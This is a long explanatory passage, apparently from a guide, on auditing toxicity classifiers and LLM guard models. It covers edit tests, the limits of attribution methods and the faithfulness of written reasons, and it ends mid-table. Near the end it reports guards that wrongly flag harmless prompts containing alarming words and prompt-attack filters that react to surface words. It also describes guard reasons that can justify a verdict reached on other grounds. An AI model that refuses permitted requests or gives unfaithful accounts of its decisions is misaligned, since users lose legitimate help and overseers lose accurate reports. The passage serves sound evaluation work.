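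### Did the sentiment classifiers ignore sentiment words?

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the system on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews. It proposed patterns such as "terrible" and "worst" for negative reviews and "excellent" and "superb" for positive ones. The edits changed the probability by an average of only 0.7 points on long reviews and 0.3 on short ones, and none of the 13 patterns tested was classed as one the models used. The researchers interpret this as a success for the method, which they say filtered out correlations the models had learned to ignore.

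A classifier with 92% accuracy on film reviews is unlikely to ignore "terrible", and the way the review was edited offers a simpler explanation for the result. An edit that removes "terrible" must keep the review negative, so it has to express the same opinion another way. The instructions forbid close synonyms, but GPT-4o could still write "I checked my watch every five minutes". If the classifier also treats this as negative, the score will barely change, even if "terrible" had a large effect in the original.

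Long reviews also contain plenty of other evidence. When a score is already extreme, even a word with a large effect on the logit barely changes the probability, so deleting "terrible" without replacing it could change it by less than the 3 points the system requires.

The study's results support this reading. All eight patterns tested on the long reviews had passed the earlier check, so the classifier overpredicted the matching sentiment when these words appeared in reviews with the opposite label. That check can't prove that the words caused the errors, but it makes it less likely that the classifier ignored them.

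Edits that keep the label therefore work well for a cue unrelated to the label, such as the name of a football club. For a legitimate cue, they measure whether the classifier treats the substitute like the original. BERT seems to have done so in film reviews but not in toxic comments, which would explain why the same procedure gave a change of less than 1 point for "terrible" and 67 points for "idiot". Edits that can change the label, such as adding "terrible" to a neutral sentence or replacing it with "excellent", are a better test of whether a classifier uses the word.

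### Choosing the edits

The simplest edit replaces one name with another. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports toxicity scores of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna". With a threshold of 0.8, a site would block only the sentence about Timberlake. The pair shows that the name affects the score, but not which score is right.

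Real posts are harder to edit than templates. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods of rewriting harmless news-site comments about Islam. Human reviewers checked that each rewrite was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same label and stayed close enough to the original meaning. The researchers then measured how the Perspective score changed for the rewrites that passed.

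| Edit | Edits that passed | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words on a list | 33% | −0.17 |
| Replace them with Christian terms | 85% | −0.08 |
| Rewrite with a language model | 62% | −0.15 |

Deletion often left broken sentences. Replacing Muslim terms with Christian ones produced fluent text, but a classifier that reacts to every religion would score both versions high. This may be why replacement changed scores the least on average, though the changes aren't strictly comparable because different comments passed for each method. Replacement also worked much worse on other topics. For example, "cisgender athletes" still refers indirectly to transgender people.

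Fryer and colleagues excluded toxic comments because removing a slur can make them harmless. The edit would then change the correct label as well as the cue, so a lower score would be appropriate. A team testing for false alarms should likewise start with harmless posts.

### A worked edit test

Suppose an alarm flags the word "gay" on a forum. The team selects harmless posts that contain the word and makes two edited copies of each. One copy removes the word, and the other makes an equally small change elsewhere, because some classifiers react to any edit. Moderators confirm, without seeing the scores, that the original and both copies are harmless. The scores in this invented example are logits, and the forum's probability threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of 1.39.

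| Original post | Edit that removes the cue | Original score | Cue removed | Control edit | Fall when cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My gay neighbour fixed our fence | My neighbour fixed our fence | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| The gay couple next door got a dog | The couple next door got a dog | 0.9 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Is the gay bar on Mill Street open? | Is the bar on Mill Street open? | 0.5 | −1.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
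| My brother is gay and hates football | My brother is tall and hates football | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| A gay choir sang at the station | A local choir sang at the station | 1.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Removing "gay" lowers the score by an average of 2.3 (standard error 0.19, 95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 2.8), while the control edits change it by an average of only 0.02. Three of the original posts score above the threshold, and all three drop below it when the word is removed but stay above it after the control edit. The classifier therefore uses the word, and this causes false alarms. Since the forum's policy doesn't treat being gay as a reason to remove a post, "gay" is a spurious cue in these posts.

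Five posts are enough here only because the effect is large and consistent. If the falls had a standard deviation of 1 and the team wanted an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.3, it would need nearly 90 posts. The team should draw them at random from harmless posts containing the word, since posts chosen for their high scores would exaggerate the problem.

The team should also test some hateful posts before it decides on a remedy. If the forum has a separate rule against hate speech, "I hate gay people" should score higher for that category than "I hate wet weather". That gap isn't evidence of a spurious cue, because the two sentences deserve different labels. The people responsible for the policy should write down when the word counts as a reason and when it doesn't, with example pairs, so moderators can apply the same ruling at the next alarm.

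## How explanations can mislead an audit

The edit test on "gay" was possible because an alarm had already flagged the word. Auditors often have no suspected cue to test and are simply asked whether a classifier relies on anything it shouldn't. Attributions are least reliable in that situation, and an explanation that misses a spurious cue can look the same as one that correctly shows no problem.

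### When nobody knows the cue

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations expose a spurious cue to an auditor who doesn't know what it is. They used images: hand X-rays for estimating a child's stage of growth, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs for identifying dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if it assigned more than 85% of images from other classes to that class once the cue was added, and as clean if the share was below 10% for every cue and class.

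The researchers examined three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions highlight pixels. TCAV tests a concept the auditor chooses. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

For attributions, the researchers scored the similarity of pairs of highlight maps. Unrelated images score close to 0, and a score above 0.75 means high similarity. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays. A high value is good in the first column of figures and bad in the others.

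| Method | Flawed model's map vs map of the tag alone | Flawed vs clean model, ordinary images | Flawed vs clean model, images with the tag | Clean model's map vs map of the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

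An auditor who knew about the tag and chose images containing it would usually see it highlighted in a flawed model's explanations. The blurred background was much harder to find, with scores of only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks in the first comparison.

Attributions also wrongly suggested that clean models relied on the tag. On dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean models scored 0.76 for similarity to the tag alone, compared with 0.71 for the flawed models, so an auditor looking at these maps would have concluded that both groups relied on it.

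The second comparison simulates an auditor who has only ordinary images. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for flawed and clean models, so it would not have alerted the auditor. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other three methods also failed, but those methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which means that their maps did differ. These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison between two separately trained clean models, whose maps might differ just as much.

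TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It produced no false positives on clean models. Its scores for other concepts, such as the bones that radiologists examine, did not reveal the problem. Training-point ranking worked only if the auditor started from an image that contained the signal.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only one group about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the flawed model a median of 4, and people who saw any of the explanations gave it 3. The explanations therefore raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 among people who saw TCAV explanations and stayed at 3 among those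 who saw SmoothGrad.

These results come from images, so applying them to text is an inference. A hospital tag resembles a strange token, a kind of cue that the better attribution methods found in the earlier planted-cue tests. A blur resembles a property of the whole text, such as its length. A text monitor can also miss a cue that is absent from the posts it compares. If the classifier relies on a football club's name but no post in either window mentions it, the name has no row in the record, and the rows for other words may look normal. A false indication would be a high value for an unusual token that doesn't affect the score, and the team can check for this by deleting the token and seeing whether the score changes.

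### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these similarity measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. When they tested artificial highlight maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 for finding a known signal and random noise scored 0.965. They propose measuring how accurately a second classifier can use an explanation to predict whether the model behind it is flawed, where 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

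For each planted signal, researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was 72 to 83% on one set of images and 99 to 100% on the other. On the second set, accuracy stayed at 98% or more even for images that didn't contain the signal and came from unaffected classes, though people could see nothing unusual in the attribution maps for those images.

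The reply shows that explanations can contain information about a hidden cue, but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem. The second classifier needed 70 models that relied on the same signal, so whoever trained it had to know the signal. A moderation team could plant a length cue in 70 copies of its classifier, but a team that already suspects length can simply lengthen some posts and compare the scores. A stronger test would be to train the second classifier on some signals and apply it to a different one.

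### Different methods highlight different words

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to an LSTM that sorts news by topic. For each pair of methods, they compared the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs, the share of these words with the same rank in both methods was below 0.1. This measure is strict, since two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. If shared words count regardless of rank, random rankings would score about 0.25, and the gradient and gradient times input scored 0.61.

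Attribution methods sometimes disagree about which word to highlight within a phrase. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) examined two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that several methods had highlighted. The plain gradient almost always selected the noun, while gradient times input selected "the" in about half of these phrases. Punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens for gradient times input and integrated gradients.

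Kamp and colleagues found that agreement was higher for phrases (0.69) than for tokens (0.61), but phrases are also easier to match by chance. When they shuffled each method's scores, the average agreement with the original scores was 0.66 for phrases and 0.58 for tokens. Agreement was therefore about 0.03 above chance in both cases.

A monitor that uses only one attribution method hides disagreement between methods. It may flag "the" or a comma when the classifier is reacting to the noun next to it, so before the team identifies a cue, it should test the effect of deleting the neighbouring words as well as the flagged token.

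Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are accurate. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) describes earlier research that rejected attention weights as explanations because they correlated weakly with the results of deletion and gradient times input. That argument holds only if those two methods are accurate. LIME and KernelSHAP may also agree because both use texts with many words missing, which can lead them to the same error.

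### Correlated words

When two words nearly always occur together, the training data don't determine how a classifier should divide the weight between them. Suppose "Semen" and "Padang" appear together in every post about the football club. One version of the classifier gives them attributions of 1.8 and 0.2, and the next, trained with a different random seed, gives them 0.2 and 1.8. Both versions classify posts about the club identically, but the probe record shows a large fall for "Semen" and a large rise for "Padang".

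Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features carry the same information, no feature ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. Retraining can produce one model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking that is faithful to both models has to reverse the order of these features, so it can't be stable.

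One study found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It recommends averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The evidence comes mainly from tabular data, and training 25 large text classifiers would take a lot of compute. An auditor could instead add up the attributions of words that nearly always occur together, which takes less compute and gives 2.0 for both versions in the football example.

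Shapley values can also credit a word that the classifier ignores if it is correlated with a word the classifier uses. Sarpong and Commey distinguish Shapley values computed by replacing missing words with a fixed reference from those computed by estimating the missing words from the ones present. Suppose "utter" and "idiot" are rare and always appear together, and the classifier adds 2 for "idiot" and nothing for "utter". With a fixed reference, "utter" gets 0. With estimation, each word gets 1, because the presence of "utter" is enough to predict the full score. Deleting "utter" would show that it has no effect on the score.

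### Texts with missing words

As described earlier, replacing words with an unfamiliar placeholder can bias a classifier's scores. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that these scores also depend partly on arbitrary factors such as the model's random initial weights. They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, for which the training data contained no correct label.

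Suppose two versions of this model both give "superb" a logit of 3, but the first gives the lone mask token 1 and the second gives it −1. The attribution of "superb" is 2 in the first version and 4 in the second, even if both score every real word identically. A monitor would show most attributions shifting in the same direction after a release, while scores on the probe set hardly changed. The team can check for this by scoring some fully masked texts with each version.

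Hase and colleagues recommend including texts with tokens removed in the training data. For each training text, they added a copy that had the original label but only 5 to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. In moderation, a copy of a toxic comment would still be labeled toxic even if its only insult had been removed, so the classifier might learn to treat the remaining words, including identity words, as signs of toxicity.

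Another remedy is to fill the gaps with fluent text, which *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does with a language model. On 50 hateful or offensive posts, this method matched the words that people had marked as evidence much better than LIME did. But this test measures whether an explanation looks sensible to people. If a classifier relied on a club's name, a faithful method would highlight the name and score lower, because annotators wouldn't have marked it. The test also covered only posts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the method favours masking words that already seem important.

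### Cues that no single word carries

Suppose a classifier has learned that long comments tend to be toxic and adds 0.05 to the logit for each word, or 3 for a 60-word post. If the monitor replaces each word with a mask token, the length doesn't change, so the cue gets no attribution. If it removes each word without replacing it, each gets 0.05 for length and none stands out. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 60 blank tokens also misses the cue, because the baseline score already includes that 3. If posts become longer, more of them will exceed the threshold while the attribution of each word stays the same.

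Dialect can be just as hard to see. A post may contain 20 regional spellings and grammatical forms that each add 0.08 to the score, for a total of 1.6, but none of them reaches the minimum change of 0.1 in the earlier alarm example. A topic can be spread across many words in the same way. Highlights can also miss the effect of word order, since highlighting two words doesn't show that swapping them would reverse the decision.

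Even a cue made of individual words can look meaningless. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave beer reviews random labels and changed the articles in the first half of each review to "a" or "the" to match its label. A moderator who saw "the" highlighted would probably dismiss it as noise. The acceptance test for a new monitor should therefore include a length or dialect cue as well as planted words.

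Highlights can't show context that the classifier failed to use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term in comments that a classifier had wrongly flagged as toxic. The word raised the score, but it was harmless in context.

A team can test these properties directly:

| Suspected cue | Direct test |
|---|---|
| Length | Add harmless sentences to harmless posts |
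| Dialect | Ask speakers to write the same harmless posts in both dialects |
| Order | Swap clauses where this doesn't change the meaning |
| Topic | Compare false alarm rates on harmless posts about different topics |

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an auditor can use an attribution to tell how a model's output responds to a small change in one feature. Their theorem, also published in PNAS in 2024, covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution must be the same as if its function were the whole model.

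The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes being tested. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition.

Let sensitivity be the probability that the auditor detects a model that responds to the feature, and specificity the probability that the auditor clears a model that doesn't, each for the least favourable model. For an auditor who sees only the attribution,

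sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also gives a total of 1. For a model with a single feature whose value is 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Behaviour near 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Steep | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Flat | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | Steep | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A classifier may not respond to a small change in a feature with an attribution of 3, yet may respond strongly to a small change in one with an attribution of 0. This can happen because the attribution depends on a baseline far from the input, while the auditor wants to know how the classifier behaves near the input.

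The theorem rules out a guarantee that works for every model in such a set, but attributions may still be useful for a particular classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

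The theorem doesn't apply directly to whole words, because a word is usually either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features only if those features take more than a few values. The theorem is a better fit for the continuous numbers in a token's embedding. But whole words have a similar problem, as the two earlier toy classifiers showed.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives up completeness, which it calls overly restrictive, and builds a new framework that keeps linearity. Without completeness, a monitor would lose the guarantee that a shift in scores also shows in the attributions.

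Direct tests escape the theorem because they score the changed input instead of inferring its score from a summary. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries n random changes of up to δ and reports a response if the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. It never accuses a model that doesn't respond, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest response that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If 2ε/Lδ is 0.2, ten trials detect 89% of the models that respond.

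The number of evaluations needed rises quickly with the number of features. In the researchers' example, testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 evaluations to reach a sensitivity of over 90%. Testing one named word in a post takes two calls to the classifier, but testing every group of three words in a 50-word post would take 19,600 edited texts. Direct tests are therefore practical only when the team has a specific question, and attributions can help the team choose one.

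### How people read highlights

People can notice a strange highlight without acting on it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a user study in which participants judged image classifiers that relied on the background. For each type of attribution, most participants said the highlights weren't where they had expected. Even so, they were uncertain whether to recommend the model.

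A highlight on an expected word can be more misleading than one on an unexpected word, because it seems to confirm that the classifier works properly. *Ben-Misandry* (2026) describes a classifier for Bengali comments that express hatred of men. SHAP and LIME highlighted the same words, and these fitted the definition of the category. But GPT-4.1 generated the comments and may have used a narrow range of phrases for each category. The highlights would look the same whether the classifier had learned to recognise hatred or just those phrases. The paper acknowledges this and leaves tests on real comments to future work.

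People also draw general conclusions from single explanations. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of an exclamation mark highlighted in a positive review, which might lead a reader to conclude that the model relies on exclamation marks everywhere. A monitor that averages attributions over many posts reduces this risk, but the risk returns when someone reads a few striking posts after an alarm.

When explanation methods disagree, many users have no sound way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate online study with tabular data, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do in 86% of responses.

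A team can test its reviewers with a blind trial. It could train ten clean copies of the classifier and ten with various planted cues, then show reviewers the attribution reports without saying which copies are clean. If the reviewers identify the clean copies no better than chance, the team shouldn't treat their approval of a report as evidence that a classifier is sound.

### Audits by outsiders

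The owner of a classifier can make the classifier's explanations look harmless while it continues to rely on a spurious cue. An outside auditor therefore can't treat explanations from the owner as independent evidence, and should run the classifier on texts the auditor chooses.

An auditor can look for false explanations by collecting many explanations and checking them for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee (2024) proves that this can take an enormous number of queries, especially when inputs have many features, as texts do. If each explanation covers only a few very similar texts, the auditor will rarely find two that can contradict each other.

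Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit of commercial moderation services by computing SHAP values themselves, which required no access to the models' weights. Besides the reliance on identity words, they found that positive words such as "lucky" helped hate speech get past OpenAI's service. An auditor can then use counterfactual edits to check whether such a word changes the decision.

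These tests require raw scores, permission to send enough queries, and a classifier version that stays fixed during the audit. The auditor also needs evidence that the same version makes decisions about real users' posts. If the auditor removes one word from 300 randomly chosen harmless posts and no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that removing the word changes the decision in no more than about 1% of such posts. This test doesn't measure the effect of length, dialect or any other word.

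## Monitoring classifiers built on large language models

Older toxicity classifiers learn a policy from labelled examples, and changing that policy requires retraining. Many guard models are language models that receive a written policy with each text they classify, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy. *DynaGuard* (2025) includes a typical prompt, written for Meta's Llama Guard. It contains an instruction to check a conversation for unsafe content, a list of 15 categories such as hate and self-harm, and the conversation itself. The model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the answer is "unsafe", list the violated categories on the second.

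Some guard models also write several sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and others list the phrases that supposedly made a text unsafe. A team has to test these outputs as it would test any attribution method before treating them as explanations.

### Explaining a verdict token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. For a guard, the natural score to explain is the difference between two logits at the position of the verdict:

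f(x) = logit("unsafe") − logit("safe")

The difference between the two verdicts' logits is a better measure to attribute than the "unsafe" logit alone, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose deleting "please" from a post lowers both verdicts' logits by 1. The "unsafe" logit would give "please" an attribution of 1, but the difference gives it 0, which is right because deleting the word doesn't make the verdict less likely.

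Some guard models have a third verdict besides "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Controversial" label for texts whose classification may reasonably depend on context or policy. A team that treats such texts as unsafe should compute attributions for the score log[p(unsafe) + p(controversial)] − log p(safe) and record this choice with its other attribution settings.

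If the guard writes reasons first, its verdict depends on both the post and the reasons. If the team deletes "kill" from a post but keeps the old reasons for classifying it as a threat, the verdict will probably stay the same, so "kill" will get no credit. The guard therefore has to write new reasons for each edited copy, which takes much longer and can add random variation.

### Policy text and user text

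Some of the attribution can go to the policy and the prompt template instead of the user's words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports that, for several language models, the words "Sentence" and "Question" had high attributions even though they only marked the parts of the prompt.

Suppose a guard's score rises by 4 only when the policy bans insults and the post contains "idiot". If the attribution method can blank out both the rule and the word, each gets a Shapley value of 2. Suppose the operator then states the ban twice, and either statement is enough. The value of "idiot" rises to 2.67, and each statement gets 0.67. The guard scores every post as before, but a monitor would record a 33% rise for "idiot".

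The simplest remedy is to keep the policy and template fixed and remove words only from the post, which gives "idiot" an attribution of 4 in both cases. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) similarly holds formatting tokens fixed and leaves them out of all comparisons. A team can also add up attributions by section. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) does this with gradient times input to compare how much a model relies on background sentences and on the question. A moderation team could compare quoted text with the user's own words in the same way, though positive and negative values may cancel when added.

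To see whether a guard follows a rule, the team can delete the rule from the policy and rescore some posts. If the guard flags insults just as often without the insult rule, it is relying on a policy it learned in training. That policy may differ from the operator's, since the Qwen3Guard Technical Report reports that public datasets and guard models apply inconsistent standards. Each edit to the policy also creates a new version of the classifier, so the team should run the probe set under both the old and new wording.

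### The cost of explaining a guard

Deletion takes 51 calls for a 50-word post, so its running time depends heavily on the time per call. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a measured time for LEG, the small guard it introduces, and cites a figure for Llama Guard. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests ARBITER, which writes out its reasoning, and LR-Guard, which replaces that reasoning with internal vectors. All times are for an H100 graphics processor, and the last column is calculated from them.

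| Guard | Time per call | Deletion for 10,000 posts of 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| LEG, 86 million parameters | 8 ms | 1.2 hours |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 59 ms | 8 hours |
| LR-Guard, 8 billion, verdict only | 70 ms | 10 hours |
| ARBITER, 8 billion, written reasons | 9,360 ms | 55 days |

Processing 50 texts at a time would reduce ARBITER's total to just over three days.

Long inputs require more computation because each call takes longer and there are more words to delete. A 1,000-word document needs 1,001 calls, and each call processes 20 times as much user text as a call for a 50-word post. A long policy adds less computation because most guards process text from left to right, so software can process the policy once and reuse the result for every post that follows it.

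A team can reduce the number of calls by deleting whole sentences first. With 50 sentences of 20 words each, this takes 51 calls, plus 20 more to test the words in the most influential sentence. Like any deletion test, this fails if two sentences are each enough to produce an unsafe verdict.

### Phrases that the guard highlights

LEG labels the whole prompt and each word in it. To get word labels for training, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why people considered each prompt safe and, separately, why they considered it unsafe, requesting a list of words each time. One question always rested on a false assumption. The researchers used the answers only if GPT-4o-mini rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one, and they kept only the words that appeared in both lists. This produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% of those in another.

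These labels record which words GPT-4o-mini marked as unsafe, but LEG's classification may depend on different words. The table compares each method's highlighted words with the labels. SHAP and LIME explained a similar classifier with no highlighting output.

| Dataset | LEG, word F1 | SHAP, word F1 | LIME, word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 80 | 46 | 32 |
| WildGuardMix | 76 | 40 | 33 |
| ToxicChat | 66 | 21 | 18 |

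LEG's lead over SHAP and LIME mostly shows that it learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini, because it was trained on that model's labels, while SHAP and LIME used them only to set a cut-off. When LEG was tested against a human expert's markings of the unsafe words in 50 AEGIS2.0 prompts, its F1 was 66, compared with 80 against GPT-4o-mini's labels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for Islam and Surdeanu's conclusion that methods applied after training are less effective.

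A masking test provides better evidence of faithfulness. On AEGIS2.0, masking the three words that LEG highlighted most confidently reduced the F1 of its verdicts from 87 to 40. On WildGuardMix, the same masking reduced a larger LEG model's F1 only from 88 to 78, so most of its unsafe verdicts must have had other support. The researchers didn't mask random words for comparison, so the drops may overstate how much the highlighted words mattered.

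LR-Guard also lists unsafe phrases, but it generates the list after the verdict, so the list can't have influenced the verdict. Both may still depend on the same words.

Highlighted phrases are still easy to monitor. For each word, a team can record a highlight rate, the share of posts containing the word in which the guard highlights it. If "kill" appears in 300 posts and the guard highlights it in 60, the rate is 20%. Each week, the team should also delete highlighted and unhighlighted words in a sample of posts. If the two kinds of deletion change the score equally, the team can learn little about the verdicts from the highlights.

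### Written reasons

A model's written reason for a decision can be plausible without being faithful to how the model made it. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) cites experiments in which coherent explanations misrepresented the model's decision process. In moderation, a guard model might flag a harmless post because it contains the word "gay", then write that the post "demeans a protected group". A moderator who reads only that reason would miss that the word triggered the flag and would look for a different fault.

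The way developers produce training examples encourages this. The prompt in *GSPR* (2025) supplies the correct label and asks a model to explain why that label applies. A guard trained on such examples learns to justify a known answer, whether or not the justification would have led to that answer.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tests whether a guard's written reasons affect its verdict. When a guard wrote new reasons for the same inputs, its majority verdict changed on only about 5% of the inputs. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is in effect fixed before it starts to reason. But a guard that reasoned well would also keep reaching the same verdict, so this result doesn't show whether the reasons matter. In Na's other test, which is more informative, a simple classifier that read the guard's internal vectors gave the harmful class a probability of about 0.67 both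 early in the reasoning and at the verdict. A more direct test would replace the reasons with an argument for the opposite verdict and check whether the guard's verdict changed.

After giving a verdict, LR-Guard can write an explanation on request. In a check of 100 examples, the explanation's conclusion matched the verdict in 85 and supported a different verdict in the other 15. Even a match is weak evidence of faithfulness, because Islam and colleagues trained this part of the system to reproduce ARBITER's reasoning.

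Some evidence also favours written reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do with similar inputs, and reports that language models' explanations of their own answers do help. A moderation team could run the same kind of test by showing reviewers a post and its verdict, with or without the reason, and asking them to predict the verdict on an edited copy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) adds that a guard's reasons should apply the written policy correctly and that its verdict should follow from them. A guard could meet both requirements and still have reacted to a spurious cue.

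*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, so results can differ between tasks and models. Written reasons are therefore most useful for choosing what to test. If the share of reasons that cite the harassment rule doubles in a month, the team should read some of those posts and delete the suspect words to see whether the classifier's decision changes.

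| Source | What it records | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | Effect of each word on the score | One call per word | Misses cues spread over many words |
| Highlighted phrases | Words the guard learned to mark | Little | May not match what drives the verdict |
| Written reasons | Rules and context cited for the verdict | Often seconds per text | May justify a decision made on other grounds |

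### LeanGuard and the case for smaller guards

In June 2026, Na released LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that classifies text in a single pass without generating reasoning. Na trained it on the labels from the 127,465 examples used to train GuardReasoner, a larger guard model that generates reasoning before it classifies. LeanGuard's average F1 for detecting harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals was 82.9, compared with 82.1 for the GuardReasoner model with about one billion parameters and 82.5 for the three-billion version. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation.

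LeanGuard and GuardReasoner use different base models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na therefore also trained one language model twice on the same examples, with and without the written reasons. The F1 was 81.4 both times, so the reasons made no measurable difference to accuracy, at least on these benchmarks.

Operators often want few false alarms, so Na also set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. LeanGuard then caught 45% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard 10%. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to set a precise threshold. Its result may also depend on how Na scored it, using the probability of the verdict token after the guard had written its reasons.

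For monitoring, the main benefit of a small guard is that it runs fast enough for a team to test it. A LEG model with 304 million parameters takes 15 milliseconds per prompt, so deletion tests on 10,000 short posts would take about two hours. LeanGuard also produces an ordinary classifier score and reads no policy text, so attribution is not split between a policy and the post.

However, the team must retrain LeanGuard when the policy changes. This may be practical, since training on a quarter of the examples still gave an F1 of 81.4, but somebody has to label examples under the new rules. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise, a 300-million-parameter model that takes the names and descriptions of its labels as input along with the text. Its average F1 on harmful prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters.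 GLiGuard flags a text if either its safety label or its harm category indicates a problem, so a monitor has to explain both outputs.

Attributions computed on a small guard can't explain a large guard's decisions, even if the two are equally accurate. In the earlier tests of language inference, BERT and RoBERTa relied on different patterns even though they were trained on the same data. The team should therefore compute attributions on the guard that makes the decisions. If that guard is LeanGuard, a larger model could still write an explanation when a user appeals, but the team would have to label it as another model's opinion. Na acknowledges that written reasons can be useful for an audit even when they don't improve the verdict.

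### Alarming words in harmless text

Guards often reject harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard flagged 23% of the prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model 20%, and Llama Guard 3 only 5%. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged 72%.

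A classifier's training data can matter as much as its design. XSTest, a similar test, includes harmless prompts such as "how to kill a Python process?". The largest LEG model wrongly flagged 1.6% of these harmless prompts after training on WildGuardMix, but 22% after training on AEGIS2.0. LR-Guard, also trained on WildGuardMix, flagged 4%.

The problem also affects prompt filters, which look for attempts to override an AI system's instructions. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five filters on ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. They then removed those words from the 113 prompts and retested the filters.

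| Filter | Ordinary prompts rejected | Prompts with alarming words rejected | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
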